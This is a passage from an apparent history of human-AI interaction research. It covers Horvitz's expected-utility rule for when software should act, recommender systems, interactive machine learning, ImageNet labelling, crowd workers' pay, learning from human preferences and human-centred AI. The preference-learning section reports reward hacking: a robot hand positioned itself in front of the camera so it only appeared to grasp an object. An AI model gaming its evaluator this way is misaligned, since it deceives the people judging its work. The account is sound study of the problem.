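LookOut could also speak through an animated character and listen for a spoken answer, so Horvitz evidently did not think the character was Clippy's main problem. According to Microsoft's web page about the research, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, he demonstrated LookOut in a national television commercial in 1998.

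### The decision rule

Horvitz based the choice between acting and waiting on expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and added up. The software either acts or waits, and the user either has the goal (here, to schedule something) or doesn't. That makes four outcomes, and each gets a utility, *u*, between 0 and 1. If *p* is the probability that the user has the goal, then:

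expected utility of acting = *p* × u(act, goal) + (1 − *p*) × u(act, no goal)

expected utility of waiting = *p* × u(wait, goal) + (1 − *p*) × u(wait, no goal)

Setting these equal and solving for *p* gives the threshold, *p\**, above which the software should act:

*p\** = [u(wait, no goal) − u(act, no goal)] / ([u(wait, no goal) − u(act, no goal)] + [u(act, goal) − u(wait, goal)])

The first bracket is the harm done by acting when the user did not want the software to act, and the last is the harm done by waiting when the user did. The more harmful an unwanted action is compared with a missed one, the more certain the software has to be before it acts.

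Horvitz also considered asking the user, which adds two outcomes. The following utilities are invented for illustration:

| | User has the goal | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Wait | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Without the option of asking, the threshold is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6, so the software should open the calendar if it is more than 60 per cent sure. The expected utilities of the three options are:

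- acting: *p*
- waiting: 0.9 − 0.5*p*
- asking: 0.7 + 0.1*p*

Waiting is best when *p* is below about 0.33, asking is best from there to about 0.78, and acting is best above that. At 0.6, acting and waiting are each worth 0.6, while asking is worth 0.76. A question is less annoying than an unwanted calendar, and it takes only a moment to answer if the user does want the calendar.

The thresholds change with the circumstances. An unwanted calendar covers less of the user's work on a larger screen, so u(act, no goal) might rise from 0 to 0.3. LookOut should then act without asking when the probability of the goal is above about 0.67, instead of 0.78. The threshold should rise when the user is concentrating hard on something else, because an unwanted action is worse then.

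### What the rule needs

The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning they match how often things happen. If LookOut gives a hundred messages a probability of 0.8, the user should want the calendar for about eighty of them. But LookOut initially learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar, which is a larger share than in most people's mail.

Half the messages in the training set call for the calendar, so a score of 0.8 there means that a message is four times as likely to call for it as not. If only one message in ten calls for the calendar in a real inbox, the others outnumber them nine to one, so the odds at the same score are 4 to 9 and the true probability is about 0.31. With the utilities above, the software would open the calendar when it should have done nothing. LookOut continued to learn from each user's behaviour, which should have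 reduced this kind of error, but Horvitz does not report how accurate its probabilities were.

The utilities are harder to get right. LookOut had default values, and users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly. The 2003 experiment suggests that people may not know what to enter. Most students who had not received suggestions did not want them, but most who had received them were pleased. Clippy's users, by contrast, became irritated when an offer they had once welcomed was repeated. Horvitz's rule treats each offer separately, so a designer has to lower the value of an offer each time the user refuses it.

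Xiao, Stasko and Catrambone (2004), in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Agent Competence on User Performance*, object that Horvitz's principles rested on intuition and that nobody had validated them. This is a little unfair to his work on timing, but he had not compared people's work with and without LookOut. Their experiment, with 51 students, showed how hard it is to measure the harm an assistant's mistakes do. When half of an assistant's answers were wrong, students rated its answers 4.6 out of 7 for usefulness, compared with 6.4 for a competent assistant. When its answers were right but half of its suggestions were irrelevant, the rating was 6.2. Students were asked only about the answers, so the result shows little about how much the bad suggestions bothered them.

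Designers still use Horvitz's reasoning. In a 2026 lecture on when software should offer help, Mutlu, who teaches interaction design at the University of Wisconsin, presents the 1999 paper as the foundational framework for proactive systems and uses LookOut as the example. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, name both Horvitz's paper and Clippy as forerunners of today's AI agents. They tested two of these agents with 31 people and found that the agents generally completed the simple tasks, but overwhelmed users with messages and acted as if they had already earned users' trust. Under Horvitz's rule, messages that take effort to read lower the value of asking, and an agent that presumes trust may act when it should ask.

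Mistakes by such agents can also do more harm than an unwanted calendar. If an agent buys a non-refundable ticket that nobody wanted, the harm might be ten times as great as in the example above. With the other utilities unchanged, the agent should ask unless it is about 98 per cent sure. Its developers would need records of a great many similar purchases to tell whether a reported 98 per cent was really 95.

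## People as teachers of machine learning systems, 2003 to 2022

LookOut learned from its user's ordinary work, because every message the user scheduled or ignored gave it another example. Most learning programs need many more examples than one person produces this way, so from the 1990s researchers in both AI and HCI designed ways for people to supply examples deliberately.

### Recommender systems

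In the early 1990s, netnews, a large set of online discussion groups, carried far more articles than its users could read. *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) used collaborative filtering, the method behind Firefly, to predict how much each reader would like an article. The researchers assumed that people who had agreed in the past would probably agree again.

Suppose Ann's ratings average 3 out of 5 and the program has to predict her rating of a new article. Ben's past ratings resemble hers (a correlation of 0.8), and he rated the article 2 points above his own average. Carol's tend to go the other way (a correlation of −0.4), and she rated it 1 point below hers. The program weights each difference by the correlation:

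3 + [0.8 × 2 + (−0.4) × (−1)] / (0.8 + 0.4) ≈ 4.7

Carol's dislike raises the prediction, and the program never has to analyse the article itself.

Researchers on recommender systems moved between HCI and AI more freely than most. The GroupLens team presented its work at a SIGCHI-sponsored conference on cooperative work. Maes, whose background was in AI, published hers at CHI in 1995. Joseph Konstan and John Riedl's group at Minnesota, which had mostly published at SIGCHI conferences, presented a paper at AAAI in 1999. Grudin names them among the few who published in both fields.

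Researchers disagreed about what the problem was. Recommendation can be treated as predicting the missing ratings in a table of people and items, or as helping people find things they are glad to have found. Konstan and Terveen (2021), in *Human-centered recommender systems*, write that researchers have struggled to balance these views since the field began. The first view made new algorithms easy to test, since anyone with a file of old ratings could do it. In 2006 the film rental company Netflix offered a million dollars to whoever could reduce its prediction error by 10 per cent. The team that won the prize in 2009 did not have to show that customers chose better films. Jannach, Pu and colleagues (2022), in *Recommender Systems*, find that most published work still consists of better algorithms tested on stored data, which may reveal little about their effects in practice.

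### Crayons

Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen of Brigham Young University wanted designers to be able to build interfaces that respond to a camera. Such an interface needs a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories, to decide which pixels show a hand and which show the table behind it. Specialists could spend weeks or months adjusting a classifier. *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction* (Fails and Olsen, 2003), a CHI paper, describes Crayons, a tool that lets designers make a classifier by painting.

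In Crayons, a designer loads a few photographs, then paints part of a hand with a "skin" crayon and part of the table with a "background" crayon. Crayons trains a classifier on the painted pixels and shows its prediction for every pixel as a transparent colour over the photograph. If part of the table is coloured as skin, the designer paints background over it and the classifier trains again. Designers could therefore control a learning algorithm through direct manipulation, in Shneiderman's sense.

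Fails and Olsen thought the cycle would work only if training took between one and three seconds. Crayons described each pixel with about 175 numbers, such as its colour and the colours of the squares around it. It then built a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about those numbers. The usual algorithm tries every possible dividing line for each question, but to save time Crayons tried only those in the middle fifth of the values. The resulting trees were much quicker to build but somewhat less accurate, which Fails and Olsen accepted because a designer could correct a mistake as soon as it appeared. They cared more about how soon the designer would have a working classifier than about how well it would do on new data, which was the usual concern of machine learning researchers.

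Five people with brief training worked on four problems until their classifiers agreed with hand-labelled answers on 98 per cent of the pixels.

| What the classifier had to find | Average time | Slowest user |
|---|---|---|
| Skin | 5 min 20 s | 7 min 0 s |
| Paper cards on a table | 2 min 30 s | 3 min 35 s |
| A toy-sized robot car | 1 min 2 s | 1 min 28 s |
| A laser spot | 39 s | 1 min 56 s |

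People who painted a little, checked the result, and painted again finished sooner than those who carefully painted a lot before checking. The study had only five users, and the researchers estimated the time for hand programming instead of measuring it. They also checked accuracy on the training photographs, so the test doesn't show how the classifiers would perform in a different room. But even if the estimate of weeks is several times too high, the time saved is still very large.

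### How people actually teach

By 2014 there were enough systems like Crayons to compare. In *Power to the People*, Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues (2014) define interactive machine learning by its updates, which are rapid, affect one aspect of the model at a time, and change it only slightly. They mainly criticize algorithm designers for imagining the teacher as an "oracle" that answers any question correctly and never gets bored.

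Maya Cakmak and her colleagues had tested this assumption with a robot that people taught by example. In active learning, the program asks for labels on the examples it is least sure about, so it needs fewer labels. The robot learned faster this way, but its teachers found the constant questions annoying, and some reported that they lost track of what they were teaching. When the robot asked only some of the time, it learned just as quickly and people liked it better. They most liked the version that waited until they said "do you have any questions?" Horvitz's rule for LookOut had also taken into account the burden each question placed on the user.

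People also reward a learner differently from how an engineer would. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and learns to maximize the total. Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal let people supply the rewards for a simulated cook that was learning to bake a cake, and their volunteers gave far more praise than criticism. W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone found the same bias when people taught a simulated frog to reach water. Because the exercise ended when the frog got there, a program could collect more reward by continuing to move than by arriving, and many of the programs learned to avoid the water. Knox and Stone could prevent this by making the program consider only immediate reward, and they later found an algorithm that could consider future rewards without this problem.

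The people teaching the cook to bake a cake also ignored an instruction to use rewards only as feedback on what it had done. They rewarded objects the cook had not yet touched, such as an empty bowl, as a hint to pick them up. Thomaz and Breazeal changed the program to accept hints, and the cook learned much better. In another study, people could teach a simulated aircraft by demonstration, by example or by feedback. They never relied on feedback alone, and generally used it after one of the other methods.

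People also learned from the systems they trained. A professional cellist who trained a program called the Wekinator to recognise her bowing discovered from its mistakes that her bowing was less precise than she had thought. Being able to reverse changes also helped people train systems. When Saleema Amershi's team added an undo feature to an image classifier, users built better classifiers in the same time, and one said that working without it had been "like typing on a keyboard without a backspace key".

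These are mostly small studies of willing volunteers, and Amershi and colleagues chose them to support an argument. Still, the frog result is hard to dismiss, because work on the algorithm alone would not have revealed the bias that caused it.

### The ESP Game

Crayons relied on a few minutes' work from someone who wanted the result. Computer vision researchers needed labels for millions of pictures, and nobody wanted to type them. In *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (CHI 2004), von Ahn and Dabbish of Carnegie Mellon University proposed getting the labels from people playing for fun.

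Their ESP Game randomly paired strangers over the internet and showed both the same picture. Neither could see what the other typed, and they scored when both had typed the same word. They had two and a half minutes to agree on up to fifteen pictures. Since the picture was all they had in common, the easiest way to match was to type something that described it. Once a pair agreed on a word, it became a label for the picture, and the game banned it the next time the picture came up, so later players had to think of new ones. When only one person was online, the game used a recording of an earlier game in place of a partner.

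Between August and December 2003, 13,630 people played the ESP Game and produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images. More than 80 per cent of them played on more than one day. Pairs of players agreed on about four labels a minute on average, from which von Ahn and Dabbish calculated that 5,000 people playing around the clock could give one label to each of the 425 million images in Google's index within 31 days. They also asked 15 people who had not played to judge the six labels on each of 20 images. On average, the judges said they would use about five of the six labels to describe an image, and they found almost none of the labels unrelated to it.

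The rules that made the labels accurate also made them general, because two strangers are more likely to agree on "bird" than on "sparrow". Banning some words only partly corrected this. Weber, Robertson and Vojnovic's *Rethinking the ESP Game*, another CHI paper, showed that a program could often predict a picture's new labels from its existing ones, so the players were adding little information.

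### ImageNet

Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) rejected the ESP Game's data when they built ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that became the standard test for computer vision. They objected in *ImageNet* that the game's labels clustered around everyday categories such as "bird", that a word like "bank" could mean a river's edge or a financial institution, and that only 60,000 of the images were public. They started instead from WordNet, a dictionary database that arranges some 80,000 noun concepts from general to specific, and aimed to collect 500 to 1,000 pictures for most of them.

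Search engines could supply candidates, but only about one result in ten showed the right thing, so people had to check them. In slides for a 2017 talk, *Where have we been?* (Fei-Fei Li and Jia Deng), the project's leaders recall their first plan, which was to hire undergraduates. They reckoned on 40,000 concepts with 10,000 candidates each, three people checking each picture, and two pictures a second:

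40,000 × 10,000 × 3 / 2 = 600 million seconds, or about 19 years

The ImageNet team next considered letting a program do part of the sorting, but decided against it because the collection could then only be as good as existing algorithms. Then they found Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can post small tasks and pay strangers to do them. From 2007 to 2010, about 49,000 workers in 167 countries labelled images for ImageNet.

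Each worker saw a definition and a set of pictures, and marked the pictures that matched. Workers made mistakes and disagreed, so the team collected several votes on each picture, and more for difficult concepts. At least ten people first voted on a sample of pictures for each concept, to show how reliable a given set of votes was. Two votes in favour and none against meant a 97 per cent chance that a picture really showed a cat, but only an 83 per cent chance that it showed a Burmese cat, so the program collected more votes on Burmese cats. When other people checked 80 concepts, they found that 99.7 per cent of the pictures were right. The 2009 version had 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories, and the collection later grew to 15 million images.

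From 2010 the team ran a yearly contest on part of the collection. In the first year the best program's five guesses all missed the right answer for 28 per cent of the pictures. By 2016 the figure was 3 per cent. Most of the improvement followed the 2012 contest, which a neural network won by a wide margin, to the surprise of Li and Deng. The algorithm's basic ideas were decades old, but earlier researchers had lacked the labels, as well as fast enough processors.

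ImageNet later drew more directly on HCI. For a contest in finding every object in a picture, the team needed to know which of 200 kinds of object appeared in each of 400,000 images. Asking about each kind in each image would take 80 million questions. With Michael Bernstein, an HCI researcher at Stanford, they arranged the questions in a hierarchy, so that if a worker said a picture contained no animal, nobody had to ask about cats, dogs or horses. They published this method at CHI in 2014. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' long account of the contest, calls annotation the most challenging of the three steps in building the dataset.

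### The conditions of crowd work

The ImageNet team needed workers to be interchangeable and out of sight, and HCI researchers were among the first to ask what this was like for the workers. In their 2013 CHI paper *Turkopticon*, Lilly Irani and Six Silberman pointed out that an employer on Mechanical Turk could reject a piece of work, refuse to pay for it and still keep it, and the worker had no effective appeal. Workers also could not see an employer's record, although employers could see workers' approval rates. Irani and Silberman had built a browser add-on that let workers rate employers and showed the ratings next to available tasks. They used the ordinary HCI method of building a tool and learning from its use to address an imbalance of power between employers and workers.

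Kotaro Hara and colleagues measured the pay in another CHI paper, *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2018), using records from 2,676 workers on 3.8 million tasks. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4 per cent earned more than the American minimum wage of $7.25. Much of the shortfall came from unpaid time that workers spent looking for tasks, starting ones they could not finish, and doing work that employers rejected. The workers had chosen to install the researchers' software, and the data are from years after ImageNet, so we can't infer from this figure what ImageNet's labellers earned.

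The anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri call such labour "ghost work", because people who use the finished product rarely know that anybody did it. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives ImageNet as an example. Crowd workers can decline any task, but those who need the money and cannot bargain are closer to Grudin's reservation clerk than to discretionary users. CHI's methods were developed for people who could choose not to use a system, and they barely addressed pay. That may be why this criticism came from researchers who also drew on anthropology and labour history.

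### Learning from human preferences

Labels work when there is a right answer, but there is no single right way to do a backflip or write a helpful reply. People can still tell a better attempt from a worse one.

Knox and Stone had built a system for such cases before their work on the frog. In TAMER (2009), a person watches a program act and presses keys to approve or disapprove. The program learns to predict the person's approval of each possible action and takes the one with the highest prediction. Nine people taught it to play Tetris, and by the third game it was clearing about 66 lines. Programs that learned from the score cleared almost none that early, but the best of them eventually far outperformed it, clearing hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games.

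In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind asked people to compare examples of a system's behavior instead of expressing approval. A person watched two short clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, a neural network that scores each clip. A second program then learned by trial and error to get high scores.

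The reward model turns scores into a predicted choice. If two clips, or two written answers, score 2 and 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is:

e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) ≈ 0.73

If the person prefers the first, training moves the two scores slightly further apart. If the person prefers the second, the prediction was further off, and the correction is about 2.7 times as large (0.73 against 0.27). Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 also give a prediction of 0.73. A generous judge and a harsh one who rank things the same way therefore have the same effect on training, which removes much of the bias towards praise that had trapped the frog. Christiano and colleagues gave a simpler reason for using comparisons, saying that people made them more consistently than they gave scores.

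With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robot tasks. On Atari games, 5,500 comparisons gave mixed results. One simulated robot learned a backflip from 900 comparisons made in under an hour, though nobody had written a scoring rule for it. Some programs also learned to look successful to the judge without doing the task. OpenAI described a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it.

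Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied this to language in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper. They began with GPT-3, a model trained to continue text, which often continued a question instead of answering it. OpenAI used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers for the model to imitate and ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to the same request. Ranking four answers yields six comparisons, so the roughly 33,000 requests in the reward model's data produced many more comparisons than requests. The model then learned to produce answers that the reward model, trained on these rankings, scored highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

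Judges preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 about 85 per cent of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73 per cent of comparisons, so the reward model learned an average of differing views. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the preferences came from a small group, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, following OpenAI's instructions. Most contractors they surveyed said they enjoyed the work and thought the pay fair, though being surveyed by their employer may have affected their answers.

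Since 2022, developers have added comparisons made by AI models that follow written principles, and have adopted methods that need no separate reward model, such as direct preference optimisation. They also rely heavily on reinforcement learning with tasks whose answers a program can check, so human judgement now supplies only part of the training signal.

### Influence and parallel invention

HCI's influence on recommender systems is clear because the same people published in both fields. Its influence on ImageNet is partial. Deng and colleagues discuss the ESP Game at length, but as a competing method whose faults they wanted to avoid, and they cite earlier work on labelling images for computer vision for the use of Mechanical Turk. AI also had some influence on the ESP Game, since von Ahn and Dabbish compare it to the Open Mind Initiative, which collected knowledge from volunteers to train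 programs.

Interactive machine learning seems to have been invented twice. Ware, Frank and colleagues used the phrase in *Interactive machine learning* (2000), a report from a machine learning group at the University of Waikato in New Zealand, three years before Fails and Olsen brought it to HCI. Amershi and colleagues found the same process, or parts of it, under several other names, including "relevance feedback" in information retrieval and "programming by demonstration", and warned that researchers could repeat one another's work.

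InstructGPT's method came mainly from AI research. Ouyang and colleagues took it from Christiano's paper and from later OpenAI work on summarising text. Christiano and colleagues cite Knox and Stone as having also learned a reward function from people, but in much simpler settings. They say their own algorithm follows the approach of Riad Akrour and other machine learning researchers in France. Their formula for predicting choices comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952, and from psychological research on choice that is older than HCI.

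Knox's career is the best evidence of a connection. He took his doctorate in AI under Stone, went on to work with Breazeal at the MIT Media Laboratory, and wrote the 2014 review with three colleagues. Crayons is the first example in the slides for his MIT course, *Interactive Machine Learning*. But one citation of his work in Christiano's paper is weak evidence of influence. InstructGPT's contractors demonstrated good answers before they judged the model's, as the people teaching the simulated aircraft had chosen to do. OpenAI's researchers seem to have arrived at that order independently.

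## Human-centred AI as a programme, 2014 to 2022

After 2012, deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on data collections such as ImageNet, improved quickly at recognising speech, faces and objects. Companies built it into products that millions of people used, including voice assistants, photo albums that sort themselves and phone keyboards that guess the next word. Programs that learn from data make mistakes their developers cannot list in advance, and this became a practical problem for both HCI researchers and AI laboratories.

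These programs also broke an old rule of interface design, that the same action should always have the same result. A voice assistant may understand a command in a quiet kitchen and miss it when the fan is on. A keyboard may suggest different words after an update. In a 2016 CHI paper whose title began "Like having a really bad PA", Ewa Luger and Abigail Sellen used Norman's word "gulf" for the distance between what people expected of voice assistants and what they got. A year later, Josh Lovejoy and Jess Holbrook of Google published advice for designers under the title "Human-Centered Machine Learning".

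### Stanford's institute

Fei-Fei Li, who had led the ImageNet project, probably did most to spread the phrase "human-centred AI". In the summer of 2016 she complained to her neighbour John Etchemendy, a philosopher who was then Stanford's provost, that the people building AI nearly all came from mathematics, computer science and engineering, and that few of them were women. The two recall the conversation in Stanford HAI's *Opening the Gate* (2019). Li then spent a sabbatical at Google, and in early 2018 she argued in the *New York Times* that "human concerns" should guide AI.

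Li and Etchemendy announced the project that October in Stanford HAI's *Introducing Stanford's Human-Centered AI Initiative* (2018), and the institute opened in March 2019. HIT Consultant (2019) lists Bill Gates, Jeff Dean of Google and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind among the speakers. The founders set out three principles:

- Researchers should study AI's effects on people and develop it accordingly.
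- AI applications should augment what people can do, not replace them.
- AI should become as subtle and nuanced as human intelligence.

Engelbart had aimed to augment people, while matching the subtlety of human intelligence is closer to McCarthy's aim. The institute took on the aims of both 1960s laboratories, but its founders did not explain what should happen when a program subtle enough to help someone is also good enough to replace them. HCI had a modest part in the founding. Li and Etchemendy name eight Stanford professors, including themselves, and only James Landay specialised in HCI.

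Other HCI researchers soon took up the phrase. Rogers, Churchill and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centred AI or AI-Enabled HCI?*, credit the Stanford institute as one of the first to publish a mission of this kind. Xu, Dainoff and colleagues (2021), in *Transitioning to human interaction with AI systems*, found about 890 papers on how people interact with AI but judged that the promotion of human-centred AI was still in its infancy. They thought AI developers were ignoring ordinary users, as the developers of the first personal computers had done until HCI researchers intervened.

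The comparison works for voice assistants, which people can stop using, but less well for one of their own examples, a face recognition system that led to an innocent person's arrest. The arrested man had not chosen to use the system, and a better screen for the police officer might not have helped him.

### Microsoft's 18 guidelines

In May 2019, a Microsoft team that included Horvitz presented a list of design rules at CHI, *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019). The team began with 168 recommendations from industry, recent articles and research papers. Three members sorted these into 35 ideas and dropped any that were too vague to design for (such as "build trust"), too specific to one kind of product, or not particular to AI, which left 20. Eleven members then spent an hour each looking for examples in 13 products and features, and merged or dropped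 rules until they had 18.

| When | What the designer should do |
|---|---|
| At the start | Show what the system can do and how often it may be wrong |
| During use | Interrupt at suitable moments; show what is relevant to the current task; respect social norms; avoid reinforcing stereotypes |
| When the system is wrong | Make it easy to call up, dismiss and correct; have it do less when unsure; let people find out why it acted |
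| Over time | Have it remember recent exchanges and learn from behaviour, but change cautiously; invite specific feedback; show what effect a user's actions will have; offer overall settings; announce changes |

The team next asked 49 people with HCI experience to test the rules on 20 popular products, two from each of ten categories such as email, navigation and music recommendation. Each participant took one feature of a familiar product and looked for places where it followed or broke each rule. After the team removed duplicates and misunderstandings, 785 answers remained. Participants reported that the product followed the rule in 313 of them and broke it in 277, and thought the rule did not apply in another 106.

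Explanations were among the weakest points. One participant could not find any explanation in a music service of why it had chosen a song. Participants disagreed about bias. One thought a voice assistant had no bias problem, while another objected that its default voice was female, like the stereotype of a secretary. A third searched a photo organiser for "black" and got pictures of family members, but no black objects or rooms.

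Participants often confused one rule with another, so the team reworded nine of them and showed both versions to eleven more experts, who preferred the new wording for eight of the nine. "Set appropriate expectations", for example, had become two rules, one about what the system can do and one about how well it does it. Five of the experts still found the two hard to tell apart.

This testing showed that practitioners could understand the rules and recognise them in real products. It did not compare versions of a product that did and did not follow the rules, so it could not show whether following them makes products work better for people. The participants were also recruited through mailing lists at one large software company, although 11 of them were university interns.

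Amershi and colleagues traced eight of the 18 rules to Horvitz's 1999 paper. They left out its central idea, weighing the expected benefit of acting against the expected harm, because an evaluator cannot see that calculation by looking at a screen. A designer who followed the rules would have made Clippy easier to dismiss, but would still not know how likely it should be that a user wants help before Clippy appears.

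### Why designers found AI difficult

HCI researchers had designed for complicated technology before, so it was not obvious why AI should be harder. Yang, Steinfeld and colleagues drew on earlier research, their own design projects and their teaching to examine this question in *Re-examining Whether, Why, and How Human-AI Interaction Is Uniquely Difficult to Design* (2020). They attributed the difficulty to uncertainty about what an AI system can do and the complexity of its output.

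Designers usually make quick sketches of many ideas and then build rough prototypes of a few. With the keystroke-level model, they could predict an expert's speed from a description of the design. But nobody can be sure what a learning program will do well until somebody has collected the data and trained it, and the program may change as people use it. A sketch of an AI product may therefore show something impossible, and the designer may overlook something that would be easy to build.

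Complex output causes trouble later in the design process. A designer can plan for both mistakes a program can make when it only sorts comments into abusive and acceptable, but nobody can sketch every mistake in advance when the program writes replies. Simulating the program with a hidden person, as in the Lumiere studies, doesn't solve this, because people and programs make different mistakes.

Yang and colleagues divide AI systems into four levels by two sources of design difficulty, uncertainty about what a system can do and the complexity of its outputs. The usual design methods work best on systems with fixed abilities and few possible outputs, and worst on those that keep learning and can produce a very wide range of outputs. Voice assistants were already moving towards the most difficult level in 2020.

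The problem also affects how companies organise work. In software teams, designers often specify the interface while engineers build what lies behind it. According to *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice* (2022), this separation may fail for AI, partly because the system's behaviour changes with its data and its outputs are hard to match to users' expectations. Amershi and colleagues had similarly called for research on how designers and model developers could work together, since only that could restore the part of Horvitz's method they had dropped.

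### Shneiderman's two axes

Ben Shneiderman, who had argued against agents in 1997, became the best-known HCI advocate of human-centred AI. He rejected the idea, built into Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, that more automation must mean less human control. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) rates automation and human control separately, which gives four combinations of high and low.

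| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | Piano, bicycle | Phone camera |
| Low human control | Clock, mousetrap | Airbag, pacemaker |

Ben Shneiderman's model for human-centred AI was the phone camera. It sets the focus and exposure and compensates for a shaking hand, while the user sees the picture before taking it and can recompose it. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, the user can correct it by touching the person's face on the screen.

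He showed how the same product could belong in any of the four cells with a device that gives hospital patients pain relief:

- A simple drip delivers a fixed amount of morphine (low on both).
- A machine chooses the dose from the time of day and body sensors, although these cannot measure pain (high automation, low control).
- The patient squeezes a trigger for more, and a lock prevents another dose for six to ten minutes (high control, low automation).
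- The patient squeezes the trigger, the machine works out a safe dose from data about the patient and the disease, and hospital staff monitor hundreds of devices from a control centre (high on both).

Shneiderman warned against both excessive automation and excessive human control. Boeing gave the 737 MAX a system that could push the nose down based on a single sensor, and did not describe it in the pilots' manual. Two of the aircraft crashed. Too much human control can also be deadly, so engineers limit what operators can do. For instance, a pilot cannot engage reverse thrust until a sensor in the landing gear detects that the aircraft is on the ground.

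One objection to Shneiderman's framework is that human control and automation conflict when a machine has to act faster than a person can. *Human-controllable AI* (2025), which supports the framework, gives the example of trading programs that could destabilise a market before any trader reacts, leaving the trader without effective control. A person cannot approve each trade if the program is to trade in milliseconds.

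Shneiderman accepted much of this. He wrote that designers should often, but not always, aim for both high control and high automation. Airbags and pacemakers leave no time for anyone to intervene, so people have to control them beforehand, through careful design and testing, and afterwards, by monitoring failures. He noted that market managers with good records of the trades can often repair the damage after a flash crash. He also thought that people should keep full control of some activities, such as playing the piano, because they enjoy mastering them.

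Shneiderman's answer works because he uses "control" broadly. A lift passenger chooses the floor but has no say in the speed, the braking or which lift comes. For any single decision, a computer either waits for approval or doesn't, so the conflict remains. People can have both high control and high automation when a task contains several decisions and they keep the ones that matter to them. The four-stage scheme that Sheridan and two colleagues published in 2000 had made a similar point. Shneiderman said the scheme was still based on the idea that full automation is the goal. That is unfair, because the scheme put the effects on the operator first.

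The framework also lacks a way to measure either axis, as Shneiderman acknowledged. Two designers could disagree about whether a navigation app gives its driver high control, and his paper offers no way to settle the question. His other open questions included fading skills and the difficulty of staying vigilant, both of which Bainbridge had raised in 1982. A pilot watching an autopilot cannot feel whether it is working, as a patient with a pain pump can.

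### Four mismatches

Shneiderman gave a reason for such design mistakes in another 2020 paper, "Design Lessons from AI's Two Grand Goals". Some AI researchers want to emulate people, to understand human abilities and match or exceed them, while others want to build useful products. He considered both goals legitimate, but thought problems arose when developers carried assumptions from one to the other. He described four mismatches. The examples in the last column come from his paper on the two axes.

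| Idea from emulating people | Alternative for useful products | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent agent | Powerful tool | Phone camera |
| Simulated teammate | Device that a person operates remotely | Surgical robot |
| Autonomous system | Supervisory control | Control centre for pain pumps |
| Humanoid robot | Machine-like appliance | Dishwasher |

He did not rule out mixing the columns, and hoped that naming the mismatches would help developers find workable compromises. But he firmly opposed treating robots as teammates. He saw surgeons and nurses as a team, and the robot that steadies the surgeon's incision as equipment they use.

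Other supporters of human-centred AI disagreed with Shneiderman. Xu and colleagues expected AI to become both a tool and a "collaborative teammate", as long as people kept the final decision. *What's So Human about Human-AI Collaboration, Anyway?* (2025), an interview study in an industrial research laboratory, offers some support for Shneiderman. The interviewees expected AI to collaborate as a colleague would, and became frustrated when it did not. Their disappointment is significant because they worked on projects meant to produce such collaboration, but it concerns the systems they had, so it is weak evidence about what a better system could do.

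### Do people and AI do better together?

Shneiderman promised that combining high control with high automation would greatly improve human performance. The founders of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI also expected AI to enhance people's work. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) was the largest test of such claims at the time. The three MIT researchers searched 5,126 papers for experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same task. They found 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 comparisons.

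They pooled different kinds of score using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, somebody with AI would beat somebody without it about two times in three. But on average the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). This second comparison is a demanding standard, and slightly harder to meet than it looks, because the higher of two imperfectly measured scores tends to be the one that got lucky.

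When people chose from a fixed set of options, as in a diagnosis, the human-AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.27. When they created something, such as a text or a picture, it did better by 0.19. The gain could be chance, since it rests on only 34 comparisons, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work mixes parts that need human insight with routine parts that AI can fill in.

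It mattered even more who was stronger. Where people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. One set of experiments with the same design shows both patterns:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

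Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine. People judging the reviews did barely better than chance, and their corrections lowered accuracy by four percentage points. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average, although researchers had put much work into both.

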